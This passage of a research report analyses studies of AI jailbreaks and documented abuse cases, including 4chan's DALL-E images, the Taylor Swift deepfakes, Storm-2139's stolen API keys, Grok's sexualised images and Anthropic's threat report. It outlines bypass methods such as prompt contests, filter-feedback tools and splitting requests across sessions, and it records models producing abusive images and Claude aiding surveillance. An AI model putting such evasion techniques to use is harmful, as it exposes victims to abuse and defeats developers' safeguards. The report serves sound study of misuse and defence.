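| Prompt-collection websites | 509 (36.2%) | Not covered |
| GitHub | Not covered separately | 36 (18.2%) |
| Security forums | Not covered | 15 (7.6%) |
| Ready-made datasets | 2 (0.1%) | Not covered |

The paper describes Discord's 42.9% as its share of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but the collection is a snapshot. The researchers designed their system to follow prompts from one platform to another but had not yet used it that way, so the figure shows where the software found a prompt, which may not be where the prompt began. The figure also depends on where the software looked. On Reddit, it followed three general forums about language models and left out r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which must have lowered Reddit's share. It covered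 no prompt-collection websites, so the data cannot show whether the shift of late 2023 continued. Counting only Discord and Reddit, Discord supplied 52% of the jailbreaks in 2023 and 58% in 2025, a small change.

The researchers altered each of the 198 prompts in 71 ways and tested the altered versions on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, 2.0% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts from Discord succeeded most often, at 2.8%, and those from GitHub least often, at 1.3%. OpenAI's models became more resistant over time, but the Claude 4 models were jailbroken more often than their predecessors.

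Safeguards very likely improved after early 2023, but the 30-fold difference in success rates is not a reliable measure of how much. Many of the 71 alterations may have spoiled a prompt that worked, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to how well the version a forum would choose to share works. The researchers also classed 45% of the responses as neutral, meaning partial or ambiguous, and did not count these as successes. A separate analysis in the same paper, based on 22,152 tests, gives success rates of 11% to 17%, which are still far below those of early 2023.

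The two studies also differ on how often jailbreaks transfer between companies' models. In 2023 the best prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded at least 91% of the time on each of four other companies' models. In 2025 only 12 of the 71 alterations worked more than 2% of the time on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These results are only roughly comparable, because one study reports its best prompts and the other reports its alterations. If transfer has become rarer, a fix by one company does more good than it used to.

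### What people type into chatbots

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied what people type to models, rather than the prompts they post for one another. Their paper, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, analysed 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. These included general chats, conversations that people had chosen to share, and records of two public contests at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in which people attacked models.

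They sorted the conversations with software that scores how toxic a text is, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's words scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. About 5% of the conversations fell into one of these two groups. They then took a sample of about 104,000 conversations and measured the complexity of the text in a dozen ways, such as its length, the variety of its vocabulary and how predictable its words were.

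The supposed jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. The researchers measured each difference with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to score higher than the other. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016, and only three exceeded 0.15 in either direction. The largest was 0.20, for length, because successful attempts were a little longer than normal conversations. In the one collection that covered a long enough period, the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way.

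Creo and colleagues' measurements do not support their broad conclusion that users are "stuck" at a modest level of sophistication while defences keep improving, and that there is no escalating arms race. The main problem is that toxicity is a poor test for a jailbreak. It counts swearing at a chatbot as an attempt but misses someone who uses a jailbreak to ask politely for malicious code. Shen and colleagues, using different software but the same cut-off, found that only 0.01% of the answers to prompts in the original DAN cluster, the best-known case, were toxic. By Creo and colleagues' definition, almost none of those conversations would have been successful jailbreaks, even if they contained forbidden advice.

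The improvement in June 2023 looks doubtful for the same reason. Creo and colleagues attribute it to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Shen and colleagues tested the June version of GPT-3.5 directly and could jailbreak it almost as easily as the March version. The June update may have made the model's language cleaner, but the large change in how hard it was to jailbreak came in November.

An arms race can also continue without prompts becoming more complex, because users can replace a blocked simple prompt with another simple one. Posted jailbreaks did grow longer during 2023, to an average of 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. They were longest in June, September and November, the months when OpenAI released updated models. That looks like a response to new safeguards, although Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant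 link between a prompt's length and its success.

Jailbreaks need not be limited by human ingenuity either. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a program that used a language model to repeatedly rework prompts that had failed, and it got 729 out of 766 to work. Creo and colleagues recognise part of this danger when they call the present balance fragile, because researchers might develop sophisticated attacks that ordinary people then copy.

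Only a narrower finding holds up, that most people who are crude or abusive toward a chatbot do not write anything elaborate. The tests on successive versions of GPT-3.5 are better evidence on the question of an arms race. They show a fix that worked well against the exact prompts but poorly against reworded ones.

### How many people try

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They screened 3,270 people, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 35.7% used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing careless and incomplete responses, they had 906 regular users left.

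The questionnaire did not use the word "jailbreak", since many people who do it would not call it that. It asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. It then asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make a chatbot "output something it intentionally refused to at first". Of the 906 users, 231 had tried, about half of them once and the rest several times. The paper reports this as 28% of the 834 people with a recorded answer about refusals, and as a quarter of the whole sample. Among the 351 people who remembered a refusal, the figure is 66%, which suggests that trying to get round a refusal is the normal reaction to one.

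The question is broad enough that somebody who rephrased an innocent request after a mistaken refusal would answer yes, as would somebody who pasted a prompt from a forum. Grosse and Ebert's figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of regular users who had tried a jailbreak in the ordinary sense by mid-2024. They did not ask where people got their methods, what they wanted the chatbot to produce or whether they succeeded. Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried (32% against 16%), and people who considered themselves good with chatbots were also more likely to have tried.

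Yu and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can write a jailbreak. They recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or below out of ten, and the researchers called them novices. They called the other half, who rated themselves six or above, experts. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, but they could not talk to one another and saw no examples. Half of each group could use ChatGPT for help.

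Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused every time. Some never got past the refusals, but many others succeeded, and a few found an approach that the researchers had not seen in any of the 448 jailbreaks they had gathered from forums and websites. Experts got more detailed answers than novices and succeeded in more ways. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

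The experts' advantage seems to have come largely from other people's work. Forty-one of them imitated existing jailbreaks, often down to the names and stock phrases. "Expertise" in this experiment mostly meant having read the forums, which supports the idea that sharing spreads ability. The novices' successes are evidence against that idea, since they had nothing to copy. Both results come from a model whose safeguards were weak by later standards. On a model protected by several classifiers, fewer beginners would succeed unaided, and a shared prompt would help them more.

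### Curiosity, play and other motives

The people who write and share jailbreaks mostly describe it as fun. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, when the DAN jailbreak was new. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most worked on their attacks in their own time and spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each. They said they were curious, enjoyed unexpected answers, and wanted to show the public that AI companies had less control over their models than the companies claimed. Some hoped for a job in the field. Others enjoyed the attention, and one had written a post that about 100,000 people saw.

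Participants also relied on one another. One compared exchanging ideas in group chats to improvised comedy, with a dozen or so active people reworking the same joke. Only one reported receiving negative feedback for publishing jailbreaks, and only once. Fortune (2023) found a similar mix of people that April: anonymous Reddit users, technology workers and university professors. Alex Albert, who ran JailbreakChat, had started a newsletter on prompts two months earlier and already had several thousand followers.

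In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 231 people had tried to get round a refusal. Of these, 129 did it to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 for entertainment, and 120 to get particular information. People could choose more than one reason. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" describes most of this more fairly than "jailbreaking".

They are probably right about most people, but more than half of those who tried a jailbreak weren't just playing. They wanted something specific that the chatbot had refused to give them. Their requests may have been harmless. One respondent was writing a book and wanted help with a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misunderstood. Some unknown share of these attempts was a response to over-blocking, and safeguards that refused fewer innocent requests would presumably reduce that share.

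Neither study was likely to find malice. Few people will admit in a survey that they wanted to humiliate a colleague. Inie and colleagues recruited people who discussed their jailbreaks openly, then included a lack of malicious intent in their definition of the activity. They acknowledge that participants would probably not have admitted to anything illegal. Their interviews are good evidence about inventors who publish under a name or a known pseudonym, but they provide almost no evidence about anyone who uses a published prompt against somebody.

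The size of a forum matters more for estimating harm than the motives of its typical member. If 99% of a forum's 229,000 members only wanted to play, the remaining 1% would be 2,290 people, slightly more than the 2,000 who misused the public post in the previous section's example. A prompt written for fun also works just as well for someone who means harm. Jailbreaks can therefore do a lot of damage even if most people who use them are only playing. But if most are only playing, that is a good reason not to treat everyone who tries a jailbreak as an attacker, for instance by banning people after a single attempt.

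### Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data, having gained 12,800 in its first six months. It had grown 17-fold by December 2025, when Reddit banned it. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, put the membership at over 229,000 and reported that the moderators and members had received no warning.

Reddit gave two reasons that do not quite match. The notice on the forum's page cited Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of the site. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* (2025) reported the same rule, but the spokesperson it quoted referred to the ban on intimate images made without consent, because members had been trading ways to make such images of real women. According to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper that summarised the story,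 Reddit's safety team removed one request for such an image, along with the result, after WIRED pointed them out. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that Reddit was protecting its business with AI companies, but offers no evidence for it.

Other platforms were tightening their rules at about the same time. X announced terms of service, effective 15 January 2026, that prohibited jailbreaking and allowed it to close violators' accounts.

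Where the members went is mostly guesswork. PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users" and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which have no central owner who could remove the prompts. It named no servers and gave no numbers. The claim is plausible, because Discord had been a leading source of jailbreaks since at least 2023. But a large share of the 229,000 members had probably not visited the forum in months, and casual readers may not have followed it elsewhere. *PrompTrend* stopped collecting data seven months before the ban, so its data does not cover the move.

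The ban could have reduced or increased harm, depending on who moved to Discord. A curious teenager who would have stumbled on the forum is less likely to find a Discord server. But if the committed members regrouped there, developers lost an easy place to watch them. The Discord users who asked one another not to repost their prompts kept them off Reddit for 142 days. Finding out which effect was larger would require comparing how many jailbreaks appeared, how fast they spread and how long they worked before and after December 2025.

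### Private groups, unused posts and unposted use

All of these counts cover only the places researchers could access. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers in a public directory, and the software behind *PrompTrend* read only public forums in English. Neither study covers private group chats, unlisted servers or the channels where criminals sell access to jailbroken models. Inie and colleagues heard of an invitation-only group even among professional testers. None of *PrompTrend*'s 198 prompts scored above 47 on the researchers' 100-point risk scale, and they take this as a sign that people keep the most dangerous techniques private. They may be right, but public posts can't show this, because very dangerous techniques might also be rare in private.

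A posted prompt may have no users. Most of the prompt clusters from 2023 disappeared within weeks. The votes on JailbreakChat come closest to a record of use because visitors could change their votes if a prompt stopped working, according to *JailbreaksOverTime*. The votes show that some people tried a prompt, but not how many tried it without voting or what they asked for. Shen and colleagues found only 79 prompts on the site and reported that it had stopped adding them by the summer of 2023.

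The largest gap in these measurements is probably jailbreak use that nobody posts. If 35.7% of British adults used a chatbot every week in mid-2024, and a quarter of those had tried to get round a refusal, that is about 9% of all adults, or roughly five million people. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had posted a jailbreak in a year, across all their sources. The two figures count very different things, and most of the five million had probably only rephrased a question. Still, almost everyone who tries to get past a refusal posts nothing about it on a forum.

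Linking posted jailbreaks to their use would require searching a developer's logs for the text of known jailbreaks and close variants. The developer could then see how many accounts used a prompt in the days after it was posted, what they asked for, and how many came back after a fix. Creo and colleagues had logs, but sorted them by tone instead of matching them with posted prompts. Developers have far more complete records, which would be the best replacement for guesses about how many people use a jailbreak and how long it keeps working in any estimate of harm.

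## Documented cases of group abuse using shared bypasses

Journalists, social-media analysts and Microsoft's lawyers have started with abusive material and traced it back to the people who made it. Counts of posted prompts don't show who was harmed. Five of the best-documented cases all involve images. One was a campaign of racist propaganda, and in the other four most of the known victims were women.

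### Racist images on 4chan, October 2023

On 3 October 2023, Microsoft made OpenAI's new image model, DALL-E 3, available to all users of Bing Image Creator, its free tool for generating pictures from written descriptions. By 5 October, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board with a long history of hate speech, were using the tool to mass-produce racist and antisemitic pictures.

Nobody has identified who first got past the filters, and it may not have been one person. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*, the first report of the campaign, noted that one picture in the users' guide seemed to rely on a method the outlet had described a day earlier, when people were using it to put fictional characters into scenes of the 11 September attacks. People making jokes and people making propaganda were apparently using the same bypass within a day of each other.

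The technique spread through threads that linked to the generator, to tips on avoiding its filters and to the visual guide. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) found that users had uploaded the guide several times to free file hosts, that it had also spread on 8kun, a similar board, and that a white supremacist author had promoted it on his website. Much of the guidance was about propaganda rather than evasion, including what makes a racist meme effective, how to add captions and which social networks to post on. The campaign falls between independent copying and organised group work, since participants shared a plan but had no assigned jobs, and anyone could join.

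Bellingcat counted 254 posts on 4chan's main political board that mentioned the generator's address in the first days of October. Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, later found hundreds of posts sharing the link, with more than 100,000 replies in total. Many of the replies included a picture that looked AI-made. Because 4chan is anonymous, one person could have written many of the posts and replies, so these figures don't show how many people took part.

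The pictures attacked Jews and migrants, and later ones seemed designed to inflame opinion about the war in Gaza. None of these reports measures how many people saw the pictures outside 4chan. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, argued that the main change was scale, because users could produce endless variations of one image and overwhelm social network moderators.

DALL-E 3 helped the campaign mostly by producing better pictures. Bellingcat gave one offensive request to three competing generators, and none refused it, but they were generally worse than DALL-E 3 at drawing complicated scenes. If Microsoft had blocked all such requests, the propagandists could still have made cruder pictures with other generators.

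There is no clear date for a fix. Microsoft promised to investigate and said it was adding guardrails, while OpenAI pointed out that Microsoft ran its own safeguards for DALL-E 3. Media Matters found that the threads continued after these promises, with users now sharing the technique along with warnings to newcomers that some words would eventually get them locked out for a while. Microsoft was also slow to respond to a separate bypass of the same generator, which an artist had used to make violent pictures of politicians. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads*, the Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler got no response about the pictures until he asked as a journalist.

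### The Taylor Swift images, January 2024

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the sexualised images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 to a community on 4chan. For weeks its members had held daily competitions to find wording that would get past the filters of popular image generators and produce sexual pictures of famous women, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024). The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) describes the competitions as a recurring challenge.

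The daily contest was an efficient way for a crowd to find jailbreaks, because many people tested wordings at once and the pictures they posted showed which ones worked. The players also didn't need any one technique to keep working, since the next day's contest would produce another.

404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the pictures to 4chan and to a channel on the messaging app Telegram, where people were making such pictures with Microsoft Designer, another free image tool. Somebody then posted them on X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* calls this a familiar pipeline, in which people organise and create abusive material on Telegram and distribute it on X. The reports do not give the number of players, and the people who reposted the images on X may not have known about the game.

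One post on X drew 45 million views in 17 hours. Counting only the number of images generated would badly understate the harm, because a few images reached so many people. A better estimate for humiliating images would count how many people saw each one, and perhaps give extra weight to viewers who know the victim.

This community also targeted other women, and a Graphika analyst quoted in CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* said that Swift was not the public figure it targeted most often. The pictures of the other women attracted much less attention, and there is no sign that any company changed its safeguards because of them.

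After the images went viral, X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days. Microsoft strengthened Designer's protections the following week, after 404 Media's reporting. OpenAI said that the images had not come from ChatGPT or its API. The competitions had been running for weeks by then, so publicity probably sped up the fix, as it did for some of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested. But millions of people had already seen the images by the time Microsoft made its change.

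Graphika reported that the players saw new restrictions as another obstacle to beat. A stronger filter therefore makes the game more interesting to them. Nobody seems to have published a test of how long Designer's new protections held. The record before January is not encouraging, since users of the same board had been evading another Microsoft image tool less than four months earlier.

### Storm-2139 and the stolen access codes

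Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that allegedly sold access to jailbroken image generators. It is the best-documented case of an organised group, though nearly all the evidence comes from Microsoft, which is suing the alleged members.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through the Azure OpenAI Service, which accepts only approved customers. Each customer has a secret code, called an API key, that lets its software use the service. The group allegedly used keys stolen from several companies, and Microsoft later said that these customers had left them exposed on a public platform. Even with a key, the model's content filters blocked many requests, so the users also needed jailbreaks.

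Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software. Providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several levels of service and price, with detailed instructions for making forbidden content. Users made the pictures. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), one program had a simple interface that let people exploit a stolen key without writing code. It also reported when the service rejected a request, which helped users work out what the filters would accept. Users reworked blocked requests and shared the methods that succeeded.

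In this case, customers found most of the jailbreaks. The creators and providers gave them the means to keep trying, and a customer who lost one key could continue with another. Account bans work poorly against such a group because the account belongs to an innocent company, and the person making the requests has no account of their own to ban.

Estimates of the number of users range from seven to more than 3,500. The amended complaint alleges that six people built or supplied the tools and seven used them, four of them to make harmful images. The other three got in but don't appear to have broken the content rules. In May 2025 Microsoft put the number of users at ten. An anonymous email to its lawyers described a relay, a server that passes users' requests to the AI service, with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email as an example of members blaming one another and did not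 endorse the figure. Even if the figure is right, many of those users may have wanted free access to a chatbot and never made an abusive image.

The network made thousands of harmful images, according to the complaint, which seeks damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. If the four alleged image-makers carried out all 2,500 between 26 July and 17 September 2024, the main period in the complaint, each averaged almost 12 a day. This estimate is rough because the complaint doesn't divide the acts among the defendants, but it suggests that a few committed users can far exceed the 2.5 outputs a day assumed in the earlier example.

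Many of the pictures were sexually explicit, violent or hateful, and they showed celebrities, other women and people of colour. Microsoft has notified the victims it could identify, but has kept their names and the pictures out of its court filings. Speaking about this kind of abuse in general, Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, said that such images damage victims' health, social lives and work, and that many victims become consumed by trying to get them out of circulation. The filings don't establish how many of the network's pictures circulated or who saw them. The group also harmed the companies whose keys it stole by using up services they had paid for.

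Microsoft's security staff noticed one stolen key in July 2024 and revoked it, but more soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft alleges in its complaint that the group would have continued past September if the company had not replaced the affected customers' keys, but it also alleges that some activity continued until at least January 2025. Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a judge let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft says it has also blocked the jailbreaks and strengthened its filters, but does not say when.

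After the seizure, members speculated about which of them Microsoft had identified. Some published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. In February 2025, Microsoft used these messages to help name four defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* reported that the company withheld the identities of two alleged members in the United States because of possible criminal cases. Microsoft also planned to refer people to the police in several countries.

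The allegations remain unproven. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that follows the case, lists the seizure order but no final judgment. The members' quarrels are fair evidence that the lawsuit disrupted this group, but weaker evidence of lasting deterrence. Microsoft told the court that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more keys.

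### Altered photographs on Gemini and ChatGPT, late 2025

The earlier groups mostly made pictures of celebrities from written descriptions. By late 2025 the main chatbots could also edit photographs users supplied, so anyone whose picture was online could become a target.

WIRED found tips on r/ChatGPTJailbreak for altering women's photographs, including some for Google's Gemini. The posts don't show who discovered the methods. Mwende, summarising WIRED's report for The Star, describes a thread whose title was a boast about how easy this was with Gemini. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and another replied with the finished picture. The person who asked didn't need to know the technique, so a count of people who use a jailbreak would leave out everyone who gets its results this way.

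Neither WIRED nor Mwende gives the number of users, and the forum's total membership can't be used to estimate it because most members had nothing to do with this thread. The harm is also hard to measure because the woman in the sari may not know the picture existed.

Some of this abuse may not have involved jailbreaking. In limited tests by WIRED, basic requests in plain English got both Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. OpenAI told WIRED that earlier that year it had relaxed some restrictions on showing adult bodies in non-sexual situations. Its rules still prohibited altering someone's likeness without consent, but a photograph does not show whether the person in it has agreed, so a safeguard must either block many innocent edits or rely on the user's claim of consent.

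Neither company announced a specific fix. Google said it continually updates its tools, and OpenAI said it acts against people who make explicit deepfakes, including by banning them. Reddit banned the forum, but anyone who had read the tips could still use them.

### Grok, where users needed little or no bypass

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to make sexualised pictures of women and children on a far larger scale than in any of the jailbreak cases. When a user asked Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph in somebody's post, it published the result as a reply.

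An investigative report had already exposed the problem in May 2025, after which Grok began to refuse requests to undress people, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*. At the end of the year X added a feature for editing any photograph on the site, and the abuse returned. The developer's own new product had undone the earlier fix, without users having to devise a new bypass.

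The practice could have spread without any one person discovering a method and sharing it. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that short, simple requests were enough. Anyone who saw a request and its result in a public thread could copy it. Interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

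The New York Times, the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the European group AI Forensics (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026) each estimated how many of the pictures were sexualised.

| Estimate | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
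| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | Not given |

The estimates are more consistent than they appear. AI Forensics judged that 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, which implies that about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children, and partly because its broad definition covers anyone in swimwear or underwear.

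These are counts of sexualised pictures, not victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Musk's picture of himself would fit CCDH's definition, as would a picture that a model or performer requested of herself. One person could also appear in hundreds of pictures.

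CCDH estimated that there were more than 23,000 sexualised images of children by scaling up from 101 in its sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty. CCDH also found that 29% of the images of children it had identified were still online after X restricted the feature.

Some of the women were actresses and influencers, and others were ordinary users of the site. One told Grok to delete a picture of her immediately, writing "I didn’t give you my permission". Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) mentions a schoolgirl whose selfie someone had altered. Grok posted its replies publicly, so a victim and her followers could come across the picture in the same conversation as her original photograph.

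X first restricted the feature on 8 January, eight days after the surge began, when it limited access to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X said it would stop Grok's public account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in other tight-fitting clothes. The restrictions didn't extend to Grok's separate app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app was still undressing real people.

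Governments reacted faster than in any of the other cases. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, and several countries opened investigations. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and began a formal investigation a week later. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act gave it limited power over AI chatbots.

Decisions have come more slowly. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that explicit pictures were still available on Grok's platform. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into the chatbot, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International,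 2026) reported that Ofcom was only then moving to decide whether X had broken the law. It also cited Reuters' finding that Grok had continued to sexualise pictures of people even when told they had not consented.

Regulators have also begun to address the sites where people post such pictures and the tools that make them. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. A European Union ban on AI undressing tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the Act, which already requires large platforms to deal with systemic risks.

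### Technique, weak safeguards and easy posting

A more sophisticated technique doesn't necessarily produce more abuse. Grok produced about 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day, by the newspaper's cautious estimate, with little or no jailbreaking. Storm-2139 used stolen keys, custom software and shared jailbreaks, and allegedly produced thousands of images in about two months.

Weak safeguards cannot explain the whole difference either. Websites built to undress women in photographs have existed for years, and they have no filters to get past. *'Nudify' apps that use AI to undress women in photos* (Murphy, 2023) reports a Graphika count of 24 million visitors to these sites in September 2023 alone. Yet experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that the public nature and scale of the Grok pictures were unique. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, attributed this to the tool's ease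 of use and its place inside a large social network. On X, one short message was enough to create and publish a picture, whereas a visitor to an undressing website had to find the site, upload a photograph, save the result and post it elsewhere.

The timing of the surge also suggests that publicity and convenience contributed to it. Output rose 14-fold after Musk's post, and there is no report that X weakened Grok's filters that day. Some of the rise may have come from the new editing feature, which had launched shortly before. Output dropped when X limited the feature to paying users, although they could still make the same requests.

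The comparison with Grok suggests that a filter may prevent most of this abuse even if a determined group can beat it. People make millions of abusive pictures when nothing stops them, but most won't bother to get around a filter. This fits the earlier argument about impulsive harms. A shared jailbreak would then be dangerous because it removes this small obstacle for everyone at once, especially if somebody packages it as a simple program or offers to make the pictures on request. The comparison could also mean that jailbreaks hardly matter for this kind of abuse. The services differed in too many other ways, including their audiences and their ability to edit photographs, for the cases to show how large the filter's effect is.

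The division of responsibility is clearer in the case of the Swift images. The players needed a way past the filters to make the pictures with Microsoft's tools, and far fewer people would have seen them without X. Fixing the generator protects future victims, while quick removal from the social network helps current ones. One picture got 45 million views, so a few hours' delay by X probably did more damage in that case than weeks of delay by Microsoft. Microsoft's delay mattered more for the women whose pictures stayed on 4chan.

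### How the cases came to light

Each case became public for a reason that would not apply to most abuse. Swift is world-famous. Storm-2139 used stolen keys, so Microsoft had a security breach to investigate and a reason to sue. WIRED's reporters found their case on a public forum, and Grok posted its pictures publicly. A teenager who uses a copied prompt to make one picture of a classmate and sends it to a private group would probably not appear in any of these records.

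The cases are good evidence of how groups divide the work, how techniques pass between them and who gets hurt. They can't be used to estimate how often groups misuse shared jailbreaks, because nobody knows how many similar groups went unnoticed. The cases also aren't fully independent, since three of the five involve image generators that Microsoft ran. Another developer might have had less abuse, or might have detected less of it.

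The absence of text from these cases is probably misleading too. Microsoft attaches hidden information to the images its AI makes, and investigators used it to trace the origin of many Storm-2139 images, even though the group's software could remove it. Abusive messages usually carry no such mark, so if a hundred people used a shared jailbreak to write insults to one person, the victim might never suspect that a chatbot had written them.

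The Grok counts are the most complete, but they cover only what the chatbot posted on X. Grok's app and website continued to let people make sexual pictures in private, and only xAI has the records that could show how many they made.

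## Reports on criminals, propagandists and extremists

Scam messages and malicious code rarely carry marks like those that helped investigators trace abusive pictures. Most of the evidence about AI-assisted fraud, hacking and propaganda therefore comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe accounts they have banned and security companies describe what criminals say and sell online. These reports describe a great deal of misuse but link very little of it to a shared jailbreak.

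### How threat reports are made

A developer investigates misuse by starting with its own logs. When its systems flag an account or somebody sends a tip, investigators read the conversations, look for linked accounts and search the internet for what the user made with the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's investigators can see a propagandist plan a campaign in Claude, but their logs don't show what happens to the campaign after that.

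Unlike forum posts, a company's logs record what people asked for, but only on that company's models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid this monitoring. Anthropic also chooses cases that are notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse, so it might well leave out a hundred people pasting the same old prompt.

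Security companies work from outside, collecting posts from forums and chat channels, and some also talk to criminals covertly. They can see what sellers offer for any company's model, but they usually can't see whether buyers got anything that worked.

Everyone who writes these reports has something to gain. Security companies sell monitoring, so they benefit if the threat looks large and growing. Flashpoint, for example, ends its monthly report by inviting readers to request a demonstration. AI developers benefit if the threat looks serious but under control. Anthropic's report uses its biology cases to argue for verifying users and keeping customers' data, and devotes a long section to Chinese competitors that copy Claude. The most reliable parts of the report are probably its admissions of failure, including a case in which Claude helped with state surveillance over many sessions and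 no safeguard intervened.

### How users got past Claude's safeguards

Anthropic describes 37 cases other than attempts to copy Claude. The table sorts these cases by the clearest method the company mentions for getting past the model's refusals or classifiers.

| Method | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared jailbreak | 0 | None |
| Prompt written down for colleagues | 1 | A Chinese state security bureau |
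| Disguising, rewording or splitting up requests | 10 | A missile-development team in Yemen |
| No method described | 26 | A fake-news producer in Bangladesh |

The count is rough, because some cases combine several methods and a few could go in either of the last two rows. Some cases may also have involved a jailbreak that Anthropic didn't describe, perhaps because the technique still works or because its investigators didn't recognise a prompt from a forum. But the company describes other methods freely, so it would probably have said so if one popular public jailbreak had been behind many of these cases.

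The Chinese bureau came closest to sharing a jailbreak. It used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned the procedure into a manual for the rest of its staff. The manual included a prompt that told Claude to act as a state intelligence analyst. Colleagues could then copy one person's work, as in the organised groups described earlier. It is unclear whether the role overcame a refusal or only set the style of the briefings.

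Splitting up the work was more common. The team in Yemen was developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building spying software, but its safeguards were less consistent when the same person broke the project into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development.

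People can think of these methods without a forum. To counter them, a developer has to review an account's whole history rather than teach a classifier to recognise one popular text, and that review is harder when people spread their work over several accounts.

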